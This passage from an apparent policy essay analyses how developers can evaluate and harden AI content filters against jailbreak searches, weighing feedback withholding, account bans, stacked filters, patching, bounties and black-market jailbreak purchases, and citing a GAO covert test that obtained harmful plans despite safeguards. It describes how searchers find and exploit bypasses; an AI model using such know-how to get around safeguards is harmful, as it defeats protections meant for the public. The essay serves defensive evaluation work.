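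American guidance is largely voluntary. In January 2025, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced a draft of voluntary practices. In August 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Such tests show how much harm a bypass could do, but not how often people will find one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft published in November, defines common terms that later standards could use for attackers' goals, knowledge and capabilities.

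NIST (2026) also announced a mathematical proof, building on Kurt Gödel's logic, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Theorems of this kind concern what is possible in principle, so the proof is a reason to plan for repairs, but it probably doesn't help estimate how many will be needed.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, and that still seems to be true. It recommends that developers report how easily people can bypass a safeguard and how often it blocks harmless requests, with separate results for each major version they offer, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. It also notes that current evaluations largely leave out access controls and monitoring after release. In the invented example, monitoring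 determines whether repairs take five days or half a day, so an evaluation without it would omit the factor on which the release decision depends.

In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, ailabwatch found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence, though not a full case, that their safeguards against biological misuse were robust. Amodei now wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing and auditing. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, "employee-like access". Evaluators with such access could check an estimate of comparable hours against private records of who has tried to misuse a model.

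### What each defence costs

The developer can also make the filter harder to search. Each way of doing so has a price, usually paid by honest users.

#### Less feedback

The developer can withhold the reason for a block, although users can still see whether a picture appears. Suppose this triples the time it takes to find a bypass, so the upper limit falls from 500 a month to 167. If the generator receives 20 million requests a day and wrongly blocks one in 2,000, then 10,000 harmless requests a day fail without an explanation. Many of those users will reword their requests and try again, which makes them look more like people searching for a bypass.

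The Instagram sellers didn't react to delayed removals, but the image developer can't take back a picture, so delay is useful mainly for penalties. If the developer closes accounts in weekly batches, their owners can't easily tell which request led to the closure. But the delay gives scammers another week to use the accounts, so it makes sense only if the filter blocks most of their requests in the meantime.

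#### Limits on accounts

The benefit of closing accounts depends on how hard they are to replace. Suppose a searcher spends 1,000 hours and loses 40 accounts for each find. If a new account takes an hour to set up, replacing them raises the total to only 1,040 hours. If the developer checks identities and a new account takes 20 hours to obtain, the total rises to 1,800 hours, and the upper limit falls from 500 finds a month to 278.

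Clymer and colleagues recommend testing account bans separately from the filter, because constant bans would leave the red team little time to test it. Testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds to their total time however long it would take to get a new account. Another team measures how long getting one takes. Experts have to estimate the time for illegal methods, such as using stolen identities, because testers can't try them.

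A safeguard can detect a suspicious user without stopping them. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), from the US audit office GAO, reports that the office obtained harmful planning information from four popular AI platforms in under 12 hours each, although it triggered safeguards such as refusals or account suspensions every time. Identity checks make it harder to continue after a suspension, but they also exclude people without the right documents and require everyone else to give up some privacy.

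#### Several filters

A second filter usually adds less protection than you would expect from its own miss rate, because the two filters tend to miss the same things, especially if both learned from the same examples. The developer can estimate how much it adds by running it on bypasses that worked against an older version of the first filter. If it stops 24 out of 40, the upper limit might fall from 500 finds to 200. That estimate is still too optimistic, because actors will adapt to both filters once they are in use.

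If each filter wrongly blocks one harmless request in 2,000, two together can wrongly block up to one in 1,000, and they also cost more to run. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) makes no claim about the best combination of safeguards against biological misuse because researchers are still working out how to measure their resilience. Until they can measure it, a developer should treat a second filter as a backup and not multiply the two miss rates to estimate how often both will fail.

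#### Rapid repair

Fast repairs also create false positives. If each patch wrongly blocks one more request in 100,000, 20 patches a month would block another 0.02%, which few users would notice. But 500 patches would block another 0.5%, or 100,000 harmless requests a day. A filter that needs constant patching can become unusable, even if the developer closes every bypass in half a day. The developer should regularly merge patches and retrain the filter, then measure the false positives again.

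Each patch also makes the original test less relevant, and after several months the filter is no longer the one the red team spent 3,000 hours testing. Clymer and colleagues include patching in the evaluation by updating the filter after a tester has obtained as many answers as a real user could use in a day. When testers find few jailbreaks, Clymer and colleagues suggest giving variations of each one to several testers, to see how much they can still get from it before the update blocks it. This tests whether a patch stops the whole technique or only the version the developer saw.

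#### Paid reports

A bounty can help the developer learn of a bypass sooner. To attract people who could sell the bypass instead, it has to pay more than they would earn from selling, perhaps $10,000 if they could make $6,000. At that rate, 20 finds a month would cost $200,000 and 500 would cost $5 million. Some of the money would go to people who would have reported the bypass for less, and the prospect of payment leads more people to look for bypasses. A dishonest finder can also sell the bypass first and report it afterwards.

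The developer in the paper by Clymer and colleagues buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. This takes a jailbreak out of circulation only if the seller doesn't sell it again, and having a reliable customer may encourage sellers to search for more. The developer can also learn from the prices without buying anything. If the price of a working bypass drops from $6,000 to $600, the filter has probably become easier to get past.

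### The objection to hidden enforcement

Withholding feedback harms everyone who has a good reason to know what the filter does. When the generator refuses to illustrate a charity's warning about fake endorsements and gives no reason, the charity can't tell whether to reword the request or appeal. Users can prove that the filter blocks pictures of one party's politicians more than another's only if they can tell when a request has been blocked.

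Hidden enforcement is especially damaging when a service gives some users worse answers without telling them. An outside evaluator might test the stronger model in the morning and a weaker one in the afternoon, then publish the average as the product's result. NTI warns that configuration changes can alter a model's measured performance without a new release, and an evaluator can't report a switch made silently. An independent red team would also waste its hours, because it wouldn't know which system it had failed to get past. Anthropic dropped a plan for silent switching in Fable 5 after users objected.

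The case for keeping exact scores secret is much stronger, since honest users rarely need them and they greatly help an automated search. Delayed account closures are also defensible if the owner eventually gets a reason and can appeal. For other hidden measures, a developer could tell the public what kinds it uses and let independent auditors see the individual decisions. This protects users less than an open system would, because they have to trust the auditors. It still seems better than letting the developer check itself, since nobody outside could spot its mistakes if it hid what it blocked.

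### Which harms the method suits

The procedure works best when harms are frequent, individually small and easy to observe. Fake endorsements meet these conditions because the developer can set a tolerable number, count many of them in advertisements, and correct its forecast after a week. Spam, most fraud and fake popularity are similar. For such harms, a wrong estimate of comparable hours leads to some days of excess harm before the developer can tighten the filter.

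This approach doesn't work when a single successful request can cause irreversible harm. Suppose the filter guarded an answer that could cause such harm, and the developer wanted at most a 1% chance that anyone would find a way past it in a year. Outsiders would put in 6 million comparable hours in that time, so the red team would need to work about 1.8 billion hours without finding a way past it. The forecast from near misses would be the only usable number, and nobody has checked such forecasts at close to that scale.

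Faster repairs also help much less. If 20 different bypasses appeared each month and each took five days to repair, at least one would be open about 96% of the time. Repairing each in half a day would reduce this to 28%, but someone who needs just one answer and hears about new bypasses can wait for the next one.

The number of requests a harm requires and the time they take matter more here than the severity of the harm. Clymer and colleagues can make a case that a safeguard will hold against a very serious harm because a novice would need weeks or months of questions to cause it, and the developer may close the jailbreak or the account in that time. They find such a case difficult to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave open the question of harms that happen quickly.

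For those harms the developer has to rely on something other than the filter's test record. It can remove the dangerous knowledge or ability from the model, which the Frontier Model Forum calls capability limitation, although this may also remove knowledge that honest researchers need. GovAI suggests offering more capable models to vetted scientists through trusted-access programmes, with extra oversight if the developer relaxes the model's restrictions. If neither is practical, a clean red-team result is not enough to justify releasing the model, however many hours the testers spent.
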